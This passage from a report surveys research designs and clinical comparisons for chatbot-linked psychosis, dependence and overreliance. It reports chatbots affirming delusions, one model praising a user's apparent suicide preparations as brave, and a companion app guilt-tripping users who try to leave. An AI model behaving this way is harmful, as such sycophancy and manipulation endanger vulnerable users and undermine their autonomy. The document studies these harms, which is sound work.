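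The study could overstate the usual effect because, apart from complete losses of access such as shutdowns, Do and colleagues included only changes that had already provoked a negative reaction. An influx of angry new posters could also change a forum's average without any regular user becoming more distressed. The researchers interpret their results as changes in what communities express, not in anyone's diagnosis. Hospital records would be a better test of whether these disruptions cause acute episodes.

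Outages are shorter but more frequent, and users get no warning. The network analysis company Ookla counted days when a service had more than ten times its usual number of problem reports. Across four major AI apps, such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* treats the December 2024 ChatGPT outage as a natural experiment and uses Reddit discussions to study people's reliance on ChatGPT.

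An outage of a few hours could show who becomes distressed or stops working without a chatbot. It is much too short to change how lonely someone is. It is also a weak test for psychosis, because a city with a million working-age adults averages fewer than one new case a day, so even a complete halt in new cases during one outage could easily be chance.

Governments can also cut off access. On 31 March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over data privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled it there. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban to study software developers, with users in France or Portugal as the comparison. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison country from the change in Italy:

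effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (France after − France before)

If hospital admissions fell by 5% in Italy and by 3% in France, the estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of 2 percentage points. But in a country the size of Italy, with roughly 35 million working-age adults, a rate of 25 per 100,000 a year means only about 730 first psychotic disorders a month, and chance alone could move that number by about 7% in either direction. An effect of 7% is implausible because far fewer people used chatbots in 2023 than now. Some users may also have got round the ban with Tor, a network that hides a person's location, as *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) points out.

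Companies often release a feature in some places before others, so researchers can compare places that have it with places that don't. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions in the United States, Britain and Canada, where a platform had introduced an AI writing tool, with petitions in Australia. The tool changed how people wrote petitions but did not make them more successful. Researchers could use a staggered release of chatbot memory or voice to look for changes in loneliness or hospital admissions, as long as these had followed similar trends in the countries beforehand.

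Releasing a feature to a random subset of users would be better still. If OpenAI gave a new memory feature to a random tenth of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, that group would be 80 million people, twice as many as a trial needs to detect one extra case of psychosis per 100,000 people a year. Few other designs could detect a difference that small. But the company would need health data on those users, and most people would probably not expect a software update to enrol them in a study of psychosis.

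Without random assignment, the choice to start using a chatbot can distort even a careful comparison. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep". They examined these users' posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum, and compared the users with similar users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants, and people who had not posted about AI assistants.

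Replika users came to write more about other people, but also used more language associated with grief, loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching people on their earlier posts makes the groups more alike, but it cannot account for events those posts don't mention. A man whose wife has just died may start using Replika and write about grief in the same week. The first forum post about Replika is also an uncertain starting date, since a person may have used the app for months before mentioning it.

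### Testing the chatbot instead of the user

Researchers can use simulated users to test how a chatbot responds to signs of illness without putting anyone at risk. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues started from 18 reported cases, three for each of six problems: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They used GPT-5 to turn these cases into 2,160 scenarios by varying the person's age, sex and income and the details of the story. They also used it to write the user's messages, which grew more alarming with each stage.

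The team sent these messages to four models, which produced 157,054 replies. The team then used another model, GPT-5-mini, to judge whether each reply after the opening small talk would make harm more or less likely. It rated 53% as helpful and 37% as harmful.

| Model | Replies rated as helpful, average across the six problems |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.8% |
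| Euryale, a model popular for role-play | 25.8% |

On average, the models gave fewer helpful replies at the first stage, when the signs of distress were still subtle, than at the next three. They did worst at the fifth stage, which only the homicide scenarios had. Models also missed indirect signs at later stages. In one scenario, a user described setting bills to pay automatically and leaving documents ready for a niece. Gemma praised this as practical and brave instead of treating it as possible preparation for suicide. A test that used only explicit statements would not have caught this failure.

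These ratings are better for comparing models than for estimating how often real conversations go wrong. GPT-5 wrote the messages, and a smaller model from the same company graded the replies, which may have favoured GPT-5. The grader saw a description of the scenario but not the earlier conversation. More importantly, all the user's messages were written in advance, so the simulated person became just as ill whether the chatbot encouraged a delusion or called for help. The study therefore cannot show that the replies made anyone worse.

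For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that reflected psychotic symptoms, such as suspicion or grandiosity, and 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. They sent all of them to three versions of ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had written it.

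All three versions did much worse on the psychotic messages than on the ordinary ones. In separate analyses of each version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages with the free version, 14 times with GPT-4o and 9 times with GPT-5 Auto, the default for paying users. These are ratios of odds, so the rates differ by less. If 5% of replies to ordinary messages were less than fully appropriate (an invented figure), a ratio of 9 would mean that about 32% of replies to psychotic messages were too, and a ratio of 43 would mean about 69%.

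The design isolates the effect of psychotic content well because the ordinary messages were otherwise similar. But each test consisted of one message and one reply, while many of the reported cases developed over long conversations. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that at least two newer versions of ChatGPT had appeared by the time the study was published, so the exact ratios are out of date. Researchers could repeat the test on every new version within days.

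Prompt tests would be most useful combined with data on people. If a new version gave safer replies in these tests, and admissions for psychosis then fell among its users but not among users of other chatbots, early illness or coincidence could not easily explain the fall. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compared several generations of GPT models, is a reason to run both kinds of study. Users had described GPT-4o's successors as cold, but, as the paper's title indicates, a loss of empathy was not the main difference. Complaints after a model change may not identify what the company altered.

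### How the designs compare

| Design | Harm it can detect | Main bias | Data needed | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Gradual change | Dropout; chatbot use in the control group | Thousands of volunteers, ideally for a year | Researchers cannot assign use that they expect to cause serious harm |
| Randomised limit or break | Dependence, lost skill, effects of heavy use | Switching to other chatbots | Heavy users' total use and repeated tests | Some people may rely on the chatbot in a crisis |
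| Case-control study | Acute episodes | Differences between patients and healthy people; faulty memory | Hundreds of patients and matched controls | Patients must be well enough to consent |
| Case-crossover study | Acute episodes after a burst of use | Early illness that drives use | Dated logs and a reliable date of onset | Logs contain private details, including about other people |
| Self-controlled case series | Acute episodes during a defined period of use | Episodes that change later use or end observation | Dates of use and of episodes | As for case-crossover studies |
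| Linked health and usage records | Acute episodes; relapses | Heavy users differ from others | Records of hundreds of thousands of users | Privacy and consent on a very large scale |
| Adverse-event reports | New or sudden acute harms | Publicity; unknown number of users | Reports from clinicians, users and families | Reports must not identify patients |
| Daily measures and panel surveys | Gradual change and its direction | Life events between measurements | At least three rounds of answers per person | Researchers must respond to signs of danger |
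| Natural experiment | Either kind, if enough people are affected | Other events at the same time; unclear dates | Outcomes before and after, and a comparison group | People have not agreed to take part |
| Simulated users and prompt tests | Unsafe replies, not harm to people | Unrealistic messages; biased graders | Access to the model and expert ratings | A good score may give false reassurance |

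## Which clinical conditions do these harms resemble, and where does the resemblance fail?

An established diagnosis gives researchers the definition they need to study a harm. Its criteria help clinicians who see the same patient reach the same conclusion, and hospitals can count cases under a shared code. Families can learn roughly what to expect from the condition's known course, and clinicians can consider treatments that researchers have tried on people who met the criteria. Without common definitions, researchers could not have estimated how often psychosis begins in the general population.

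Acute episodes mostly fit definitions that psychiatrists already use. The student who became manic while writing his thesis had a condition that doctors knew how to recognise and treat, whatever ChatGPT had contributed. But psychiatrists have no agreed way to describe the chatbot's part in such an illness. When changes are gradual, it is often unclear whether the person is ill.

### Shared delusions, drugs and machines

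In the classic account of *folie à deux*, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to a close companion who had been well. Chatbot cases are similar in that many users who became deluded had spent long hours alone with a chatbot that supported their beliefs. Nielsen and Osler object that the roles do not fit, because a chatbot has no illness to pass on, and the companion in the classic account had accepted an absurd idea but was not insane. In the San Francisco case, the idea also came from the patient, not the chatbot.

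Shared psychosis (folie à deux) was listed in earlier editions of the two main diagnostic manuals, but neither the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 nor the World Health Organization's ICD-11 keeps it as a separate disorder. There are therefore no current criteria to apply to chatbot cases and no code for counting them. Doctors traditionally treated shared psychosis by separating the two people to see whether the belief faded in the one who had adopted it. The equivalent would be taking away the chatbot, though no published case has tested this on its own.

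Substance-induced psychosis is a more useful comparison because its criteria cover timing. Under DSM-5, the delusions or hallucinations must begin during or soon after intoxication or withdrawal, and the substance must be able to cause them. Symptoms that began before the substance use, or that last for about a month after it ends, suggest an independent illness.

A similar rule for chatbots would help sort the known cases. The San Francisco patient would meet it, because her first delusions appeared during a night of heavy chatbot use and cleared within about a week of her admission. A patient who already believed in a conspiracy before first opening ChatGPT would not. Chat logs record the time of every message, so they are more precise than most drug histories. But the timing of the San Francisco patient's delusions is equally consistent with lost sleep or her stimulant as the cause.

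The requirement that the substance can cause the symptoms is harder to meet for chatbots. Researchers have given volunteers THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, and observed brief psychotic symptoms, but they have no comparable evidence for chatbots. Chatbot use also has no obvious unit of dose, since an hour spent asking for recipes is a different exposure from an hour spent discussing prophecies. Nielsen and Osler note that even with drugs, predisposition seems to matter as well as the substance. A sizeable minority of people with substance-induced psychosis later develop schizophrenia, so a doctor who attributes an episode to a chatbot should still follow the patient up.

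Delusions about machines are much older than chatbots. Nielsen and Osler cite an 1810 account of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. In 1885, the psychiatrist Victor Kandinsky described a patient who thought his tormentors were using a machine to put images into his head. In the early 2000s, psychiatrists discussed whether a person's experience of being a webcam was a new form of psychosis. This history suggests that the theme of a delusion follows the technology of the time while its form stays much the same. The history is less useful for understanding how delusions develop, because a chatbot can answer a user's questions and add new details to their theory, which Matthews's imaginary loom could not do.

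### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Nielsen and Osler object to "AI psychosis" as a category mainly because it covers too much. They quote a definition by Yeung and colleagues that includes any "onset or exacerbation of adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of AI. A woman with an anxiety disorder who worried more and slept less after weeks of chatbot use would qualify, even if she never lost touch with reality and knew her worries were excessive.

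They also argue that the subject of a delusion is a poor basis for diagnosis. A belief that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatments. Doctors do not diagnose all these patients with "neighbour psychosis", and grouping patients because their delusions involve AI could hide similar differences.

The term "AI-induced psychosis" avoids some of this confusion but makes a stronger claim about cause. Nielsen and Osler compare it, at its worst, to speaking of "job loss psychosis". Losing a job might contribute to an illness, but few psychiatrists would treat it as the whole explanation. The labels could also discourage people from seeking help. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot may hide it from a doctor for fear that the doctor will call it psychotic.

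Nielsen and Osler still see reasons to keep the term in public debate. It is memorable, it draws attention to companies' design choices, and without strong regulation it may be one of the few ways to put pressure on those companies. These reasons are political, and they do not make the term any more useful to a doctor choosing a treatment.

Clinicians still need shared wording, because a record search cannot find cases that nobody has described. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma says he prefers "AI-associated psychosis" because it does not imply that the chatbot was the cause. A doctor could record the ordinary diagnosis, such as mania with psychotic symptoms, and add when heavy chatbot use began and what the chatbot's replies contributed. Researchers could then count cases without first agreeing that there is a new disease.

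A separate diagnosis would be justified if these patients' illness followed a distinctive course or responded differently to treatment. Suppose 80% of them stayed well for five years after giving up chatbots, compared with 50% of similar patients whose first episode had nothing to do with AI. Doctors would then have a practical reason to tell the groups apart. No study has followed enough patients to make this comparison.

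### Gambling and gaming disorder

Gradual changes may resemble a wider range of conditions than acute episodes do, and some of these are not diagnoses. The table shows how each typically looks in people who do not use chatbots.

| Possible counterpart | Loss of control | Distress | Impairment | Insight | What happens on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling or gaming disorder | Central | Common | Debts, neglected work or study | Often partial | Craving, often relapse |
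| Dependence on a therapist | Sometimes | When the therapist is away | Decisions wait for the next session | Usually present | Sadness, eased by a planned ending |
| Coercive relationship | The partner takes control | Fear | Lost friends, money or freedom | Often comes late | Possible danger from the partner |
| Grief | Not typical | Intense | Usually temporary | Full | The loss has already happened |
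| Automation complacency | None | None until an error | Errors go unnoticed | Poor | The person has to check or do the work again |

Most researchers start from gambling and gaming disorders. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the three core features of gaming disorder in ICD-11: impaired control, increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continued gaming despite negative consequences. The pattern typically lasts for 12 months. DSM-5 has nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, including withdrawal symptoms, deceiving others and needing to play more. To be diagnosed, a person must meet at least five within 12 months.

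According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), ICD-11 includes both gambling and gaming disorder, while the current edition of DSM-5 recognises gambling disorder but lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. Neither manual includes a disorder of chatbot use.

Some users describe their experience in terms that match these criteria. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who reported being addicted to chatbots. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation, 32% conflict with other parts of life, 23% relapse and 19% distress when the person could not chat. One user kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and felt chest pain when doing anything else. The symptoms the researchers coded do not include tolerance, a need for ever more of the activity, which is a standard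 component of addiction.

The researchers looked for posts about addiction, so these percentages describe people who already saw themselves as addicted. The rates also vary with the sample and how researchers code it. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analysed teenagers' posts about Character.AI and again found that conflict was prominent, but only 4.7% of the posts described a relapse. Shen and colleagues' figure for relapse would have been 13% instead of 23% if they had used all 334 entries as the base.

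*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) found similar accounts in two Reddit forums, one of them devoted to chatbot addiction. One user had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot. Among those who stopped using chatbots, some tried to rebuild their days around exercise and other people, and some reported that their distress continued.

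Many of these users have full insight. One wrote on Reddit that the hardest part was, in the researchers' paraphrase, "knowing it isn't real, but being too used to it to stop". Someone with a delusion that a chatbot loved them would be convinced the love was real. The two people therefore need different help, even if both spend eight hours a day talking to the same companion.

Vasiliu describes a treated case that shows both distress and impairment. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression created five virtual lovers modelled on an idol and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters and ruled out romantic themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. The case suggests that changing how a person uses a chatbot can sometimes help without a complete ban, but his recovery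 may have had other causes.

Chatbot use least resembles gambling in how the rewards arrive, because a slot machine pays out unpredictably while a chatbot answers every time. Shen and colleagues think the appeal of chatbots is getting exactly what one wants with almost no effort. Some participants in the British trial wanted a chatbot more while liking it less, which resembles addiction, though the changes were small. Quitting is also different, since a gambler can avoid casinos for life but an office worker may have to use a chatbot every day.

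### What dependence scales measure

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that most questionnaires take their criteria from behavioural addictions, on the untested assumption that problematic AI use has the same structure as gambling or gaming. One study borrowed seven items from a questionnaire for fast-food addiction.

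Some scales also add up answers about different things. One included items on whether people found it difficult to stop using ChatGPT, felt it was like an intimate friend, and always preferred it for finding information. A librarian who strongly prefers ChatGPT for searches and a lonely teenager who cannot stop talking to it might get similar totals, though only the teenager has an obvious problem.

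Studies of AI dependence often use questions that don't match their definition of the problem. Of seven studies that defined it as relying too much on AI for thinking, only two used questions about that, while three used questions about addictive behaviour. Of six that defined it as emotional dependence, only one clearly measured that. Their results are hard to combine because two papers about "AI dependence" may describe different groups of people.

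*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, drew on several scales for problematic use, emotional dependence and addiction, and removed overlapping items. Removing the overlap does not show that the scales measure one condition. Research on social media use has a similar problem. According to *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026), the main questionnaires adapt criteria for drug addiction and produce a single total score, although recent evidence casts doubt on that approach.

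The scales can produce very high rates of dependence and addiction. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% were dependent on AI at first and 24% a semester later, and a survey in which 33% of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates had addictive patterns of use. A questionnaire that classes a third of students as addicted is probably counting much ordinary use as addiction.

### Therapists, partners and bereavement

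Some people depend on a chatbot much as they might depend on a therapist. One Reddit user in the study by Shen and colleagues credited a "comfort bot" with helping them work through trauma and seek medical care. Some dependence is normal in therapy, and a good therapist notices it, talks about it and prepares the patient for the end of treatment. Chatbot use has no planned end, and because the chatbot is almost always available, a user may not discover how dependent they are until an outage.

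Repeatedly asking a chatbot for reassurance closely resembles a pattern clinicians know from health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Sarma told UCSF Magazine about a colleague's patient who worries about her health and describes the same ache to ChatGPT 20 times a day. Each reply is sensible and reassuring, but the repetition could make her anxiety worse. Clinicians treat this pattern partly by helping patients resist asking for reassurance. Her distress and compulsion fit a condition that clinicians already treat, so there is no need for a new diagnosis.

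These harms can also resemble a coercive relationship, a term that describes how one person treats another and does not imply that the victim is ill. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users called Claude "Master" or "owner", asked permission for basic decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Like someone with a controlling partner, such a user can stop trusting their own judgement. But these users asked Claude to take control, whereas a coercive partner imposes it, often with threats. Sharma and colleagues note that adults sometimes choose to give up authority to someone else, and they do not regard this as harmful in itself.

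A company can also design its product to put pressure on people who want to leave, and we can criticise that design without diagnosing the user. Shen and colleagues quote a message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to users about to delete their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared".

Users' reactions when a company changes or withdraws a companion chatbot most closely resemble grief. After Replika removed erotic role-play, users described anger, distress and a sense of loss, which Vasiliu compares to withdrawal from an addiction. These reactions also fit mourning, and the difference affects what might help. Someone in withdrawal might benefit from staying away from companion apps, while someone in mourning mainly needs time and other people's understanding.

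Most grief is not an illness. DSM-5-TR and ICD-11 both include prolonged grief disorder, but the diagnosis requires the death of a person, so even a user who mourned a chatbot for years would not meet the definition. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress after the sudden loss of a digital support service may be an expected response and a matter for consumer protection. If so, advance notice and a way to save old conversations might help more people than treatment would.

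### Where reliance becomes overreliance

Automation complacency is a failure to check a machine because it is usually right. For example, a driver may follow a navigation system past a "road closed" sign. The driver feels no craving or distress, and may not realise anything is wrong until the road ends. The misplaced trust and unchecked answers among chatbot users resemble automation complacency more closely than they resemble any psychiatric disorder.

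*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that research on decision aids has a fairly clear test for overreliance, which is whether people accepted the machine's answer when it was wrong. This test doesn't work for emotional support, because a researcher cannot mark a user's wish for comfort as incorrect, and any limit on how much comfort is too much would be arbitrary. The paper therefore looks at the character of the reliance, and draws the line where it becomes compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's autonomy.

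The team applied this idea to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Replika and Character.AI. They looked for 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether one's feelings were justified. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but harm linked to the relationship with the chatbot appeared in only 10.5%.

The larger figure is not alarming by itself. The most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy, and five conversations contained 61% of the user messages with any of the behaviours. Nguyen and colleagues worry more when several behaviours recur together, such as dependence, distress and deference to the chatbot's judgement, and do not treat a single behaviour as evidence of a problem.

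Their measure of harm is also debatable. It included dependency, which overlaps with the behaviours that were supposed to predict harm. It also included negative emotions, even when they came from a helpful realisation, as when a participant recognised after a conversation that she should not have made fun of her boyfriend's interests. On the other hand, transcripts omit harm that users never mention, and they seldom show whether someone has tried to stay away from the chatbot. The team found compulsive return to it only once.

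### A contented user with no diagnosis

Daniel, an invented example, is a 34-year-old accountant who has a chatbot write all his personal messages. He started two years ago with a difficult letter to his brother. Now he pastes in every message from his girlfriend, mother or friends and sends the suggested reply unchanged. This takes about 20 minutes a day. He does well at work, sees his friends every week and says he is happy. His girlfriend, who does not know about the chatbot, thinks he has become more thoughtful.

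Gaming disorder does not fit Daniel's case. He has never tried to stop, so there is no sign of impaired control, and the chatbot leaves him more time for other activities. If the nine DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder applied to chatbots, he might meet two, because he conceals his use from his girlfriend and it has grown from one letter to every message. A diagnosis requires five. He is also not grieving, and nobody is coercing him. Automation complacency can't be tested by checking whether he misses factual errors, because his replies contain none.

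The chatbot might accept invitations he would have declined, or smooth over a quarrel he and his girlfriend needed to have. After two years, his friendships would partly rest on decisions he did not make. Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, this would be disempowering if the messages did not reflect his values, but only delegation if they did.

Real users have gone further than Daniel. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more in which Claude wrote users' romantic messages word for word and gave them instructions, such as to wait three or four hours before sending one. Some users expressed regret after sending Claude's words, but Daniel has felt none, perhaps because he no longer writes drafts of his own to compare with the chatbot's.

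A symptom checklist misses this kind of change because its questions cover things a person notices and dislikes. Daniel would not report that his chatbot use takes up too much time, because it saves him time. He might not report feeling worse than before, because his idea of a normal message may have shifted along with his habits. Only Daniel fills in the checklist, although the person most likely to object is his girlfriend, who believes she is reading his words.

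Sarma's team is developing a screening questionnaire that comes closer. Besides the usual warning signs for gambling and gaming, it covers whether people can still complete tasks without a chatbot, whether they prefer it to family and friends, and whether they believe it over human experts. Sarma says none of these new factors is necessarily a problem on its own. Daniel could not reliably answer the question about completing tasks, because he has not tried to write a message alone in two years.

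He could learn more by writing each reply himself for two weeks before looking at the chatbot's version. If his replies usually matched the chatbot's, it would mainly be saving him effort. If he kept refusing visits that the chatbot would have accepted, it would have been changing how he lives. And if he spent an hour unable to answer his mother, he would have lost either a skill or the confidence to use it.

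### The case against a new disorder

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, argue that nobody should call a behaviour addictive without convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment. They find no such evidence for ChatGPT. They see worry about chatbots as another moral panic over a new technology that has spread quickly. Calling heavy use an addiction could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

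Daniel's case supports their side. People have long borrowed words from greeting cards, secretaries and articulate friends, and a doctor who diagnosed him would be treating a man who functions well and has no complaint. Nguyen and colleagues raise a related concern, that labels such as "overreliance" can contain assumptions about how people ought to seek comfort. The label could be especially unfair to someone with few other sources of support. Zhu and colleagues found that users often resist being portrayed as irrational, even when they describe distress.

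The argument is less convincing for the heaviest users. Shen and colleagues collected accounts of neglected schoolwork and repeated failed attempts to stop, and the man with five virtual lovers had lost sleep and was struggling at work. These accounts are mostly anonymous and unverified, so they do not establish a new disorder, but they are a reason to examine such people individually by the standards of control, distress and impairment that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues demand.

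A change can also be harmful without being a disorder. If Daniel's girlfriend agreed to marry him partly because of messages he had never thought about, she would have a serious grievance, though neither of them would be ill.

### Models from outside diagnosis

Factory noise can damage hearing slowly and painlessly, without workers noticing, so employers measure the noise and test workers' hearing before anyone complains. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends a limit of 85 decibels averaged over an eight-hour day. Such a limit protects workers without anyone having to decide who is ill.

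A similar limit for chatbots would need a reliable link between exposure and harm, which researchers do not have. Hours of use are a poor measure, since Daniel's 20 minutes a day could affect his life more than a programmer's eight hours. In the British trial, attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot, so a simple cap on warmth would also be hard to justify. Limits might work better for narrower risks, such as long late-night sessions, which could plausibly cause harm through lost sleep.

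Nguyen and colleagues propose a more flexible version, in which the chatbot responds to a recurring pattern of use. If a user keeps asking it to judge their relationships, it could ask what they think before giving its view. This would suit Daniel, because he would have to write a sentence himself before the chatbot wrote one for him. But a company can detect such patterns only by analysing intimate conversations over time, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could become surveillance. They argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence.

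Monitoring side effects in psychotherapy is perhaps the better model for gradual changes. Therapy can help a patient's depression and still leave them dependent on the therapist or in conflict with their family. Patients therefore report on some questionnaires which unwanted effects they have noticed, how much each one bothered them and whether they think the treatment caused it. An effect counts even if the patient has no second diagnosis, and it does not mean that the treatment has failed.

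Chatbot users could answer similar questions, but most never agreed on a goal with anyone, whereas a therapist and patient can compare progress with the goal they set. Daniel could create a baseline by deciding to use the chatbot only for difficult letters and checking every few months whether its role has grown. Because he might not notice the changes that matter most, he would also need to write some messages unaided and ask people close to him what they have noticed, which would mean telling his girlfriend about his chatbot use.
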